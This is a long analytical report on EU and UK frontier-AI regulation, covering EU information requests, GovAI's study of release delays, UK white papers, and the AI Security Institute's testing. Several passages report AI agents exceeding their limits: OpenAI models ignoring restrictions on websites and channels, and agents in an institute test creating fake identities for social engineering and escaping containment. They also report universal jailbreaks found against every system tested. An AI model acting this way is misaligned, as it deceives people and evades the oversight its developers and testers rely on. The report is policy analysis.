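The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under Article 91 on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that by 26 August a Commission spokesman had said that requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. An article on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which cannot be right given the spokesman's statement. That date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn announcement, posted on the weekend of 29 August.

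The companies very probably had to reply, though the title of the letters has caused some confusion. Mätzler reports that it was "Simple request for information", and in EU competition law a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. According to the article on Mondaq, the AI Act has a similar option only for requests about AI systems, and a model provider can be fined for ignoring a request. The wording of Article 91 and a statement by Virkkunen are better evidence than the title. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply" the information. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament earlier in 2026 that requests for information "will become mandatory" from August, according to Agence Europe.

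According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received letters with questions on safety, and about 20 others received letters with questions on copyright and training data. Some accounts say that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but that figure seems to be the total for both groups.

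The safety questions were about how companies run their security and testing. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises an interview that Virkkunen gave to Euractiv, lists several subjects:

- protection of the models and the buildings that house them, including against theft by people or by other AI systems
- the access that companies give to outside evaluators
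- what companies do about the evaluators' safety recommendations
- how companies monitor the use of a model after its release

The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work. Virkkunen said the models had become so advanced that assessing them took great expertise and enough time. These questions suit a small office well because it can learn how a company treated its evaluators without running any tests itself. A company that gave its evaluators three days and ignored their advice would have to say so or risk a fine for misleading the Commission.

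The copyright letters went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, according to the article on Mondaq. The duty to publish the summary had applied for a year by then, and it is one of the easiest in the Act to meet. About 20 companies had apparently not met it, which is good evidence that the duty had limited effect while the Commission could not enforce it.

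Virkkunen did not name the recipients at first. In October she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The Commission had not written to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some of them, so a company's absence from the list does not mean the Commission was satisfied with it.

In September, after further reports of OpenAI models ignoring limits on which websites and communication channels they could use, a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to put their affairs in order. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, and was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this. Without them, the Commission would struggle to evaluate a dangerous model safely under Article 92, since the July incidents began with tests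 that companies had failed to contain.

Virkkunen convened the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss the incidents. Punto Informatico soon afterwards reported the requests for information as a Commission investigation into the two American companies, but such requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation. As far as published reports show, the Commission had not fined a model provider or ordered one to change or withdraw a model by early December 2026.

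Virkkunen has also suggested that companies' warnings about their own products may be partly marketing. In October she said that a company should not put a system on the market if it says the system is very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The advice is sensible, but it would not have applied to the most powerful model in the Hugging Face attack, which was not on the market.

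### Whether regulation keeps models out of Europe

Critics of the AI Act often warn that strict rules will lead companies to release their best models in Europe late or not at all. The most systematic evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The study compares release dates in the EU and the UK with those in the United States, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

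The study found that companies had delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). Its total of 68 cases therefore seems to count a model twice if it was affected in both places. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support.

However, this regulation was mostly data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, and the researchers think the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced those laws more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should be "calibrated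 to the risk" of regulatory delays.

The headline figures are a poor measure of what Europeans missed, because they combine delays with models that never arrived and give minor releases the same weight as major ones. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, so the combined rate for the other three companies was below 11%. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks. The EU waited for such a model once, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though European developers could build on the model from the start.

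The study has not been formally peer-reviewed. Its judgements about causes are less certain than its dates, because companies have a reason to blame regulation in public when a product is not ready. The study also covers only four American companies, so it can't show whether the rules discourage smaller developers or Chinese ones.

The study's main limit for the AI Act is that it covers only ten months in which the duties for general-purpose models applied, and none in which the Commission could enforce them. A company that thought a fine unlikely had little reason to delay a release because of the Act. The finding therefore counts against claims that the Act was already keeping models out of Europe before August 2026, but it cannot settle whether enforcement will do so.

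Delays became less common over time, and the researchers found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. By then companies were releasing some of their most capable models, such as Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. US export controls also led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. The researchers conclude that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

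## How UK policy turned from uses to models, 2023 to 2024

In March 2023, while the European Parliament was preparing binding duties for every foundation model, the British government decided it was too early to impose any. In February 2024, it argued that such duties would probably be necessary for a few developers eventually. It passed no AI law between those dates, but it moved much of its money and attention from the uses of AI to the most capable models.

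### The March 2023 white paper

Ministers set out their plan in a white paper, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). They asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people should be able to challenge a harmful decision

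The principles had no legal force, and regulators could decide which of them mattered in their fields. The government expected to later introduce a statutory duty for regulators to take the principles into account, but said it would drop the idea if the system worked without one. Even with the duty, a regulator could consider a principle and conclude that it needed to do nothing. The principles gave people no new rights or routes to redress. The government also decided against creating an AI regulator, which it thought would cause confusion and conflict with the work of existing regulators.

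A central team in government would keep a register of AI risks, watch for new ones and check whether regulators were interpreting the principles consistently. If it found a risk that no regulator covered, it could suggest changes, such as widening a regulator's remit. The team would also monitor AGI. The UK government gave "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk, and added that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk.

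Ministers accepted that foundation models did not fit this arrangement, because a large language model was unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit and a defect in one could quickly affect every product built on it. They still thought it "premature" to regulate the models directly, because researchers disagreed about how the models worked, what risks they posed and even what they could do. The government also feared that making developers too responsible for what other companies did with their models would hamper innovation.

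The main measure it suggested for the models themselves was a legal duty to report those over a certain size. Officials could then track the compute that companies used for training, which is easier to monitor than data or talent. This idea deserved more than a brief mention. Uncertainty about what the models could do was a good reason to avoid detailed safety rules, but also to make companies tell the government what they were building. The duty would have placed only a small burden on a handful of large firms.

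The white paper gives the example of a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants and may discriminate against some of them. The government proposed that the equality, data protection and employment-agency regulators issue joint guidance on matters such as detecting bias and checking suppliers. The vendor of the hospital's hiring tool would have learned from this guidance what regulators expected of it, but the language model's developer would not have had to do anything.

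### The competition regulator's review

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used its existing powers to begin reviewing foundation models in May 2023, and published its first report that September. According to the government's later summary, the CMA found that the technology could bring many benefits to consumers but also enable firms to gain or entrench market power.

The CMA proposed seven non-binding principles for the market. Developers should have continuing access to inputs such as data and computing power, and the market should have a diversity of models, both open and closed. Businesses should have a choice of how to use models and the flexibility to switch between them. Fair dealing would rule out anti-competitive conduct, such as tying a model to another product to shut out rivals. The last two principles were transparency about a model's risks and limits, and accountability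 for what it produces.

In an April 2024 update, the CMA reported more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving the same six firms: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It worried that firms controlling inputs such as chips and data could restrict access to them, that firms already strong in consumer or business markets could limit customers' choice of model, and that partnerships could reinforce both kinds of power. The hiring tool's vendor, for example, might rent computing power from a company that also owns a stake in the vendor's model supplier and sells a rival hiring tool.

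The CMA could investigate such links under merger law only if a deal gave one company enough influence over another. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft's investment in Mistral, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, did not qualify. Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller AI developer, did qualify, but the CMA cleared it. Parliament gave the CMA stronger powers over large digital firms in May 2024.

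The CMA's review is good evidence that a regulator with a broad enough remit could examine model developers directly without a new AI law, which supports one part of the government's approach. But the CMA's remit is competition and consumer protection, so it could examine whether a hospital had a real choice of model, not whether those models could help someone attack its network.

### From the Taskforce to Bletchley

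The Foundation Model Taskforce was at first mainly an industrial project. In April 2023 ministers gave it an initial £100 million, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. They modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Covid-19 vaccines, and planned to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying them for public services. They wanted the UK to have "sovereign" capabilities and cited research suggesting that wide use of such models could triple national productivity growth. Safety was part of the plan from the start, largely because ministers thought people would not adopt systems they did not trust.

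The emphasis changed within months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and a few days later signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the Taskforce. Hogarth had written in the *Financial Times* that April that companies should slow the race to build "God-like" AI. In the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak still spoke of growth and better public services, but also of a duty to future generations to develop AI safely. The Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, with testing as its main work.

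In its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, CLTR, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, welcomed the white paper's recognition that foundation models might need different rules. It also told DSIT, the department in charge of AI policy, that concern about "societal-scale risks" had grown since March.

Before the summit that Sunak had called for November, the government published papers on frontier AI. A discussion paper on capabilities and risks covered harm to society, deliberate misuse and the possible loss of human control. Another paper described nine safety practices for developers, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting their weights, and deciding in advance what precautions a more dangerous model would need. The EU's Code of Practice later included versions of these three practices. The British paper on safety practices was only guidance, but the technology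 secretary also asked seven leading companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did so before the summit.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. In it, they recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, deliberately or by accident, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights. The declaration created no legal duties, but governments with very different views of AI committed to a common account of the danger. The countries at the summit also agreed to produce an international scientific report on advanced AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

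On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that states should help test the next generation of models before and after release. Companies promised the new Institute "priority access" to their systems. These promises gave the government a way to learn what a model could do before the public had it, which the white paper had not provided. But they did not settle which models a company had to submit or how long testers would have, and the Institute could not compel a company to cooperate.

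### The conditional case for binding duties

On 6 February 2024, the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to the consultation on the white paper of the same name. The response includes another fictional recruitment case, and the difference from the first shows how the government's thinking had changed. Count Your Pennies Ltd, an accountancy firm, buys a shortlisting tool from Quantum Talent Technologies. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, Ms Smith, who brings a discrimination claim. The tool is biased because a foreign company trained the underlying foundation model on biased employment records.

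The government did not suggest joint guidance this time. It observed that the law often holds the last company in the chain liable, and sometimes the one directly above it. Ms Smith could probably pursue the accountancy firm, but holding the model's developer responsible under equality law would be difficult. A developer that faces no liability has less reason to remove the bias, and firms like Count Your Pennies may decide that AI tools are not worth the legal risk.

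The UK government concluded that many regulators struggled to enforce existing rules against the developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI", the term it now used for frontier AI. These developers had the least clear legal responsibilities, although their systems posed some of the greatest potential risks. Most respondents who addressed the question had also doubted that existing law would divide responsibility fairly. Ministers now feared that developers had too little responsibility, a change from March 2023, when they had mainly feared giving them too much.

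The duties the government was considering included transparency about training data, risk management, corporate governance, and action against misuse or unfair bias. They would apply only to the few companies with the most powerful general-purpose systems, so the plan had no equivalent of the EU's lower tier of duties for every GPAI model. The government suggested a threshold that combined training compute with tests of capability in risky areas. Half of those who answered the consultation question on compute thought compute was an inadequate proxy. The government partly agreed, but noted that some controls might have to apply before anyone could test the model.

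It set several conditions for legislating:

- existing measures no longer reduced the risks adequately
- it was not confident enough that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks
- it had found targeted measures that would significantly reduce the risks without unduly harming innovation or competition

By the government's own account, the third condition was already close to being met, since regulators could not easily reach the developers. It also had doubts about the second, warning that companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems, that their commercial incentives might not match the public good, and that voluntary promises would be harder to oversee if more firms built such models. It also reported that AI developers and copyright owners had failed to agree a voluntary code on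 the use of protected works. Copyright is a different problem from dangerous capabilities, but the failure showed that a voluntary process can do little when companies have a lot to lose by agreeing.

The other two conditions left more room for delay. The AI Safety Institute had just begun testing, so ministers had little evidence on whether existing measures were adequate, and they had not decided what to require. They listed open questions, including whether some capabilities should trigger limits on releasing a model's weights and when it might be necessary to pause a model's development. They set no date or measurable test for any of the conditions, so a government could wait as long as it judged its understanding incomplete.

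The main reasons for waiting were that early rules might miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. The EU's compute threshold soon became less reliable, which gives some support to the concern about rules going out of date. But that concern is a better argument for rules that officials can update than for no rules, and the government was itself proposing "dynamic thresholds". A simple duty to notify the government of large training runs, or to give the Institute access, would also have been less likely to go out of date than a detailed list of safety tests.

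Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Sanchez-Graells, in *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, found "very little movement" from the original proposals and called much of the government's response self-congratulatory. The law firm Travers Smith, in *The UK's approach to AI regulation*, saw a potential change of direction in the case for binding requirements. They were describing different parts of the policy. The five principles still had no statutory backing. Most respondents to the consultation had favoured a duty on regulators, but the government remained reluctant to rush one. It now accepted the case in principle for binding requirements on model developers, but had not yet legislated.

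The government promised to consult experts in the summer and to publish an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024. Sunak then called an election for 4 July and lost it, which left the question to a Labour government with its own plans for legislation.

### The Lords committee's objection

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought that the government had already become too concerned with extreme risks. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), appeared on 2 February, four days before the consultation response, after an inquiry that began the previous July. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee found that policy had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety". It wanted the government to do more to promote the technology's opportunities and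 to tackle near-term security and societal risks. It warned that the UK would otherwise fall behind competitors and come to depend on foreign companies for a critical technology.

The committee based this partly on a forecast of how AI was likely to develop over the next three years, which it compared with the white paper's approach (Antoniou, 2024, *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*). It thought existential risks would almost certainly not materialise in that time and were highly unlikely to do so within a decade. It was more worried about cyberattacks, terrorism, disinformation and synthetic images of child sexual abuse, for which existing models could already be useful.

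The committee also examined whether regulators could do the work the white paper had given them. According to Travers Smith, the committee said that several regulators, including the CMA and the communications regulator Ofcom, had no staff dedicated to AI governance. They could probably do more than this suggests, since the CMA had just produced a detailed study of foundation models with staff who also had other jobs. But the government's spending supports the committee's broader concern about capacity. The government had started the Taskforce with £100 million, while the February response offered £10 million to build AI expertise across all the regulators. The department's own AI staff had grown from about 20 in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of the year, including those at the Institute.

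The committee also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Officials who rely on a few developers for expertise and access may adopt rules that suit those developers and burden their smaller rivals. The Bletchley promises made this more plausible, because the Institute needed the companies' goodwill to do its work.

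The committee objected that ministers had neglected harms from deployed systems in favour of risks from general capabilities, but it also wanted more support for industry. Some of the present dangers it wanted more action on, such as cyberattacks, were also part of the Institute's work. The committee's forecast is a good argument against spending most of the effort on extinction, but a weaker one against testing advanced models, since the same tests can show whether a model helps with crimes people already commit.

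The government had answered some of the criticism in the February response, which covered discrimination, fraud, elections and copyright as well as advanced models. It replied formally to the committee on 2 May 2024, according to Parliament's record of the *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024). The Lords did not debate the report until 21 November, when Labour was in office. Lord Vallance replied as minister, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). As Sir Patrick Vallance, he had led the review that warned against regulating AI too early, a warning the white paper cited in March 2023.

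## How the UK AI Security Institute tests models, and what it cannot require

The British government's conditions for binding rules depended on evidence about what the most capable models could do. The institute that Sunak had announced at Bletchley Park took on the job of collecting it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of DSIT, a government department, and its staff are civil servants. It has no statute of its own, and it cannot fine a company, stop a release or require a company to hand over a model.

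DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the tasks of testing advanced models, researching AI safety, and sharing what it learned. Ministers said at the time that it would not be a regulator.

The institute has more money and people than most bodies of its kind. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* puts the budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British figure, which implies about $80 million for AISI. The institute has said it employs more than 100 technical staff, against 38 people in the safety team of the EU's AI Office, but it lacks that office's legal powers. The latest Budget added £500 million for work that includes testing frontier AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but that money must also pay for cyber defences and the protection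 of schools, hospitals and councils.

### One evaluation from start to finish

EU law requires the developer in the earlier example, which plans to launch a model on 1 September, to notify the Commission months in advance, but in the UK it can choose whether to involve the government. Most large developers have voluntary agreements to give the institute models before release, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

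If the developer offers access from 1 August, the two sides still have to agree which version the institute will test, for how long and with what tools. The testers would want a version with few safeguards, like the one outside evaluators get under the EU's Code. They would also want the finished model, because further training in August could make their results out of date by launch.

The institute then tests what the model can do. Its cyber tasks range from apprentice to expert level. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its chemistry and biology tests include writing laboratory protocols, which the institute compares with PhD-level experts' work. Its autonomy tests cover simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. They also cover skills a model would need before it could do anything more dangerous.

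In separate tests of a model's safeguards, the testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round its safety rules. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, which is still not long for a determined criminal. The testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined.

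The developer learns about the weaknesses while it can still fix them. Results can also reach ministers quickly, because the institute is part of a government department. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also an AI adviser to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The public learns less because, although the institute publishes some evaluations, it says its work is too sensitive for it to publish all its methods. This is reasonable for a test of weapons knowledge, but it means outsiders cannot repeat the work.

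Suppose the model completes 23 of 40 simulated attacks in the institute's tests but 10 in the developer's own. The developer may think the institute gave the model unrealistically good tools. The developer can still launch on 1 September as planned, without appealing, because the institute's findings are not binding. The institute can argue its case, brief ministers and publish whatever the access agreement allows. Ministers can press the developer or warn likely victims. Under the AI Act, the Commission could respond to the same result by restricting or withdrawing the model.

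One advantage of the British arrangement is that a company can show the institute a dangerous model without risking a fine, whereas anything it shows the AI Office could become evidence for one. This may make companies more open, and it helps to explain why they have given a foreign government some of their most sensitive systems. But the arrangement depends on companies wanting to cooperate, and Parliament has little means of judging how well it works. In a letter of 7 September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked to meet the institute in July and had waited almost two months for a confirmation.

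### Late and refused access

Companies were slow to keep the promises they made at Bletchley. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet let the institute test a model before release. Access improved later that year, when the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch. But access remained uneven. Google told *TIME* in 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it.

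In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But that summer the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, and Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, describes a "major panic" among people outside the United States who work on AI policy.

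In September, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Mythos 5.1, from the AI Security Institute. The government replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The reply did not address the complaint about Anthropic. In a letter published that month, the institute confirmed that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1.

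The White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. If so, Anthropic may have been willing to cooperate but unable to. The Indian Express notes that ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name the others. He conceded that a country reliant on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

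A British law requiring access would not fully solve this. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a company given contradictory orders by the British and US governments would very probably obey the US government and give up British sales. Such a law would help more against a company that objected to testing only because it was inconvenient.

The AI Security Institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but only after release, when it is too late to recall them. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Testing a closed model therefore also gives a rough forecast of what anyone will be able to download half a year later.

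### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

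In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle argued that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said its staff were scientists and should not decide what counted as bias or discrimination. He also said growth depended on security, because businesses would use AI only if they could trust it.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's remit. He warned that this could leave a range of harms unaddressed, including some that the AI Security Institute had previously promised to study. Its original plans had included the effects of AI on society.

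Kyle's argument about scientists and politicians is weaker than it sounds, because scientists can measure bias without making the political decision about how much the law should allow. The institute could run the name-swapping test on CVs and leave the judgement to regulators and courts. For cyberattacks, it already measures what a model can do and leaves ministers to decide how to respond. A better defence is that the institute has limited staff and other public bodies already deal with discrimination. However, those bodies have struggled to hold model developers responsible, as the government had accepted a year earlier.

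It is hard to tell how much changed in practice. DSIT quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change", which is consistent with the ban on bias work only if the institute had been doing little of it. The institute continued to study some effects on society, including how AI models persuade people, and to work on loss of control, which is not clearly a matter of "security". In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle told Parliament that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

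The institute might therefore test whether the model underlying the hospital's hiring tool could help someone attack the hospital's network, but not whether it marks down foreign qualifications. Within a month, the EU Code's drafters had made a similar choice about discrimination.

### What the tests have found

The institute's most influential finding, reported in December 2025, is that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling roughly every eight months. Researchers estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, find the longest tasks a model completes reliably, and compare models released at different times. The institute also reported that models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and that one model had completed a task that would need a person with up to ten years' experience.

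The estimate soon became out of date. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The difference is large over any length of time. For a model that can now complete one-hour tasks:

| Doubling time | Length of task after two years |
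|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 hours |
| 5 months | About 28 hours |
| 4 months | 64 hours |

These projections assume that the trend will continue, which it may not. They also depend on which tasks the researchers choose and how well they estimate how long those tasks take people. But the direction of the revision matters for policy, because a government that planned around the December figure would have prepared too slowly.

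A long sequence in which each step depends on the last shows more about real attacks than separate tasks do. In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack that it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. The model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. In May the institute reported that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

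Each version had only ten attempts, so chance could explain the rise from three successes to six. Completing the second simulation is better evidence of progress, since no model had done so before. Neither network had staff defending it, so the results show that these models could probably take over a weakly defended network, but not how they would do against a bank with a good security team.

The tests affected policy within weeks. On 15 April 2026 two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models could do work that had previously required rare expertise. Quinn reports that they cited the institute's testing and gave a doubling time of four months. Kendall later said that the Mythos evaluation had made other countries "extremely interested" in working with the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on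 AI security, minister says* (2026). Although the institute had no powers, it had helped to change the government's advice to every business in the country. That advice was about defending against the models and placed no duty on the companies that made them.

In August 2026 the institute reported a failure in its own testing, in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that the agents created fake human identities and used them for social engineering, or deceiving people to obtain information or access. He counts this as one of three major incidents in which agents got out of their test environments, another of which involved OpenAI. He objects to the word "rogue" because it attributes human motives to software and obscures other questions.

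The 8% figure does not measure how often the agents would do this in ordinary use, since the institute designs its tests to bring out dangerous abilities. But it shows that a well-funded government tester can have the same trouble with containment as the companies, which weakens the idea that moving dangerous tests from companies to the state would by itself make them safe.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

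The institute's most prominent warning relied much less on its own tests. On 29 November, its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) described how AI companies were using AI to build their next models. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, and it appeared the next day.

The directors thought this use of AI could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. According to Inc. Russia, they drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. The main figures came from the two companies.

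| Measure | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks in which Claude did most of the work, under human supervision | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| Work by AI agents that an average OpenAI researcher managed each day | About half a working day | Nearly six eight-hour days |

AI also played a substantial part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research work, though the company had not recorded any case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

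The directors wrote that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Part of their argument holds even if AI does not take over the whole process. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, a company has to use other AI systems to check the work, and mistakes those systems miss can carry over into the next model. This could happen with the 26% of tasks that Claude already leads, without any further breakthrough.

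Developers also use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Governments and outside researchers can therefore learn about new abilities very late. The institute's method of testing just before launch has the same weakness, because by then the model may already have helped to build its successor.

The companies' figures show that researchers now use AI heavily, but are poor evidence of how much research has sped up. An agent can work for 48 hours and produce something the researcher throws away. Anthropic has acknowledged that it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The companies also have reasons to exaggerate, since rapid progress impresses investors, and perhaps to understate, since it invites regulation. The institute could not require either company to hand over the underlying records.

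Some outside evidence supports the broad picture. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic, estimated that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Critics replied that Anthropic had removed too much from the public report for outsiders to judge its rigour, and that the gains might come from spending much more on computing power. The essay, written by an OpenAI employee, accepts that people must stay in control of AI development, but argues that the debate often confuses the question of control with the ordinary use of AI to improve AI. OpenAI has an interest in that distinction, but it is useful. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly show people using AI in research, and are much weaker evidence of how soon people might stop directing it.

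The directors' main conclusion was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" about this. They did not know when progress might speed up or by how much. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow it, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. The directors acknowledged that much of their data came from the developers' internal estimates.

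They were firmer about safety techniques, which they said had "significant limitations". They found "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". This is the best-supported claim in the letter, because the institute has spent years testing safeguards and has found a way past every one. Some of the coverage implied a stronger claim. The lack of evidence that the techniques will work doesn't show that they will fail, but it is a good reason to want more evidence before relying on them.

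The institute planned to publish draft standards within weeks, before a G20 meeting in Miami. They would cover monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. Developers currently set their own limits, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to them. The standard on automated research could be the most valuable, because the government might learn through it about models that never reach its testers. But all the standards would be voluntary, so a company could still keep its research private.

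## UK attempts to legislate for the most capable models, 2024 to 2026

In early December 2026, no British law required an AI developer to let the government test a model before releasing it. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but two and a half years later it had not published a bill. The nearest substitute was a clause in a cyber security bill that Parliament had not yet passed.

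| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Security duties for hospitals, energy suppliers and other essential services | Law since 2018 |
| Wider security duties, with a clause on AI agents | In a bill before Parliament |
| Emergency power to shut down AI systems | Proposed by individual MPs and peers |
| Ban on developing superintelligence | Proposed by a backbench MP |
| AI Safety and Security Bill with a new regulator | Recommended by a committee of MPs |
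| Cabinet committee, voluntary standards and an international "Manchester Compact" | Announced by the government |
| Binding duties on the developers of the most powerful models | Promised in 2024, with no bill published |

### The promised bill

Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It attached none of the conditions that the Conservative government had set out that February. The King's Speech on 17 July, which set out the new government's plans for the parliamentary session, was vaguer. It said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

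That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a *Financial Times* conference that he wanted to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the AI Security Institute into an independent public body. He expected to legislate within a year. The law would have been fairly modest, since it would have required little more of the companies than they had already promised.

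The government then delayed the bill twice. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had postponed it because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June Kyle was planning to introduce a "comprehensive" bill, also covering copyright, in the next session of Parliament. Peers had spent that spring fighting the government over the use of creative works to train AI. The next session began in May 2026, but no such bill followed. The government's update to Parliament on its AI policy on 7 September 2026 still did not list a bill on frontier AI.

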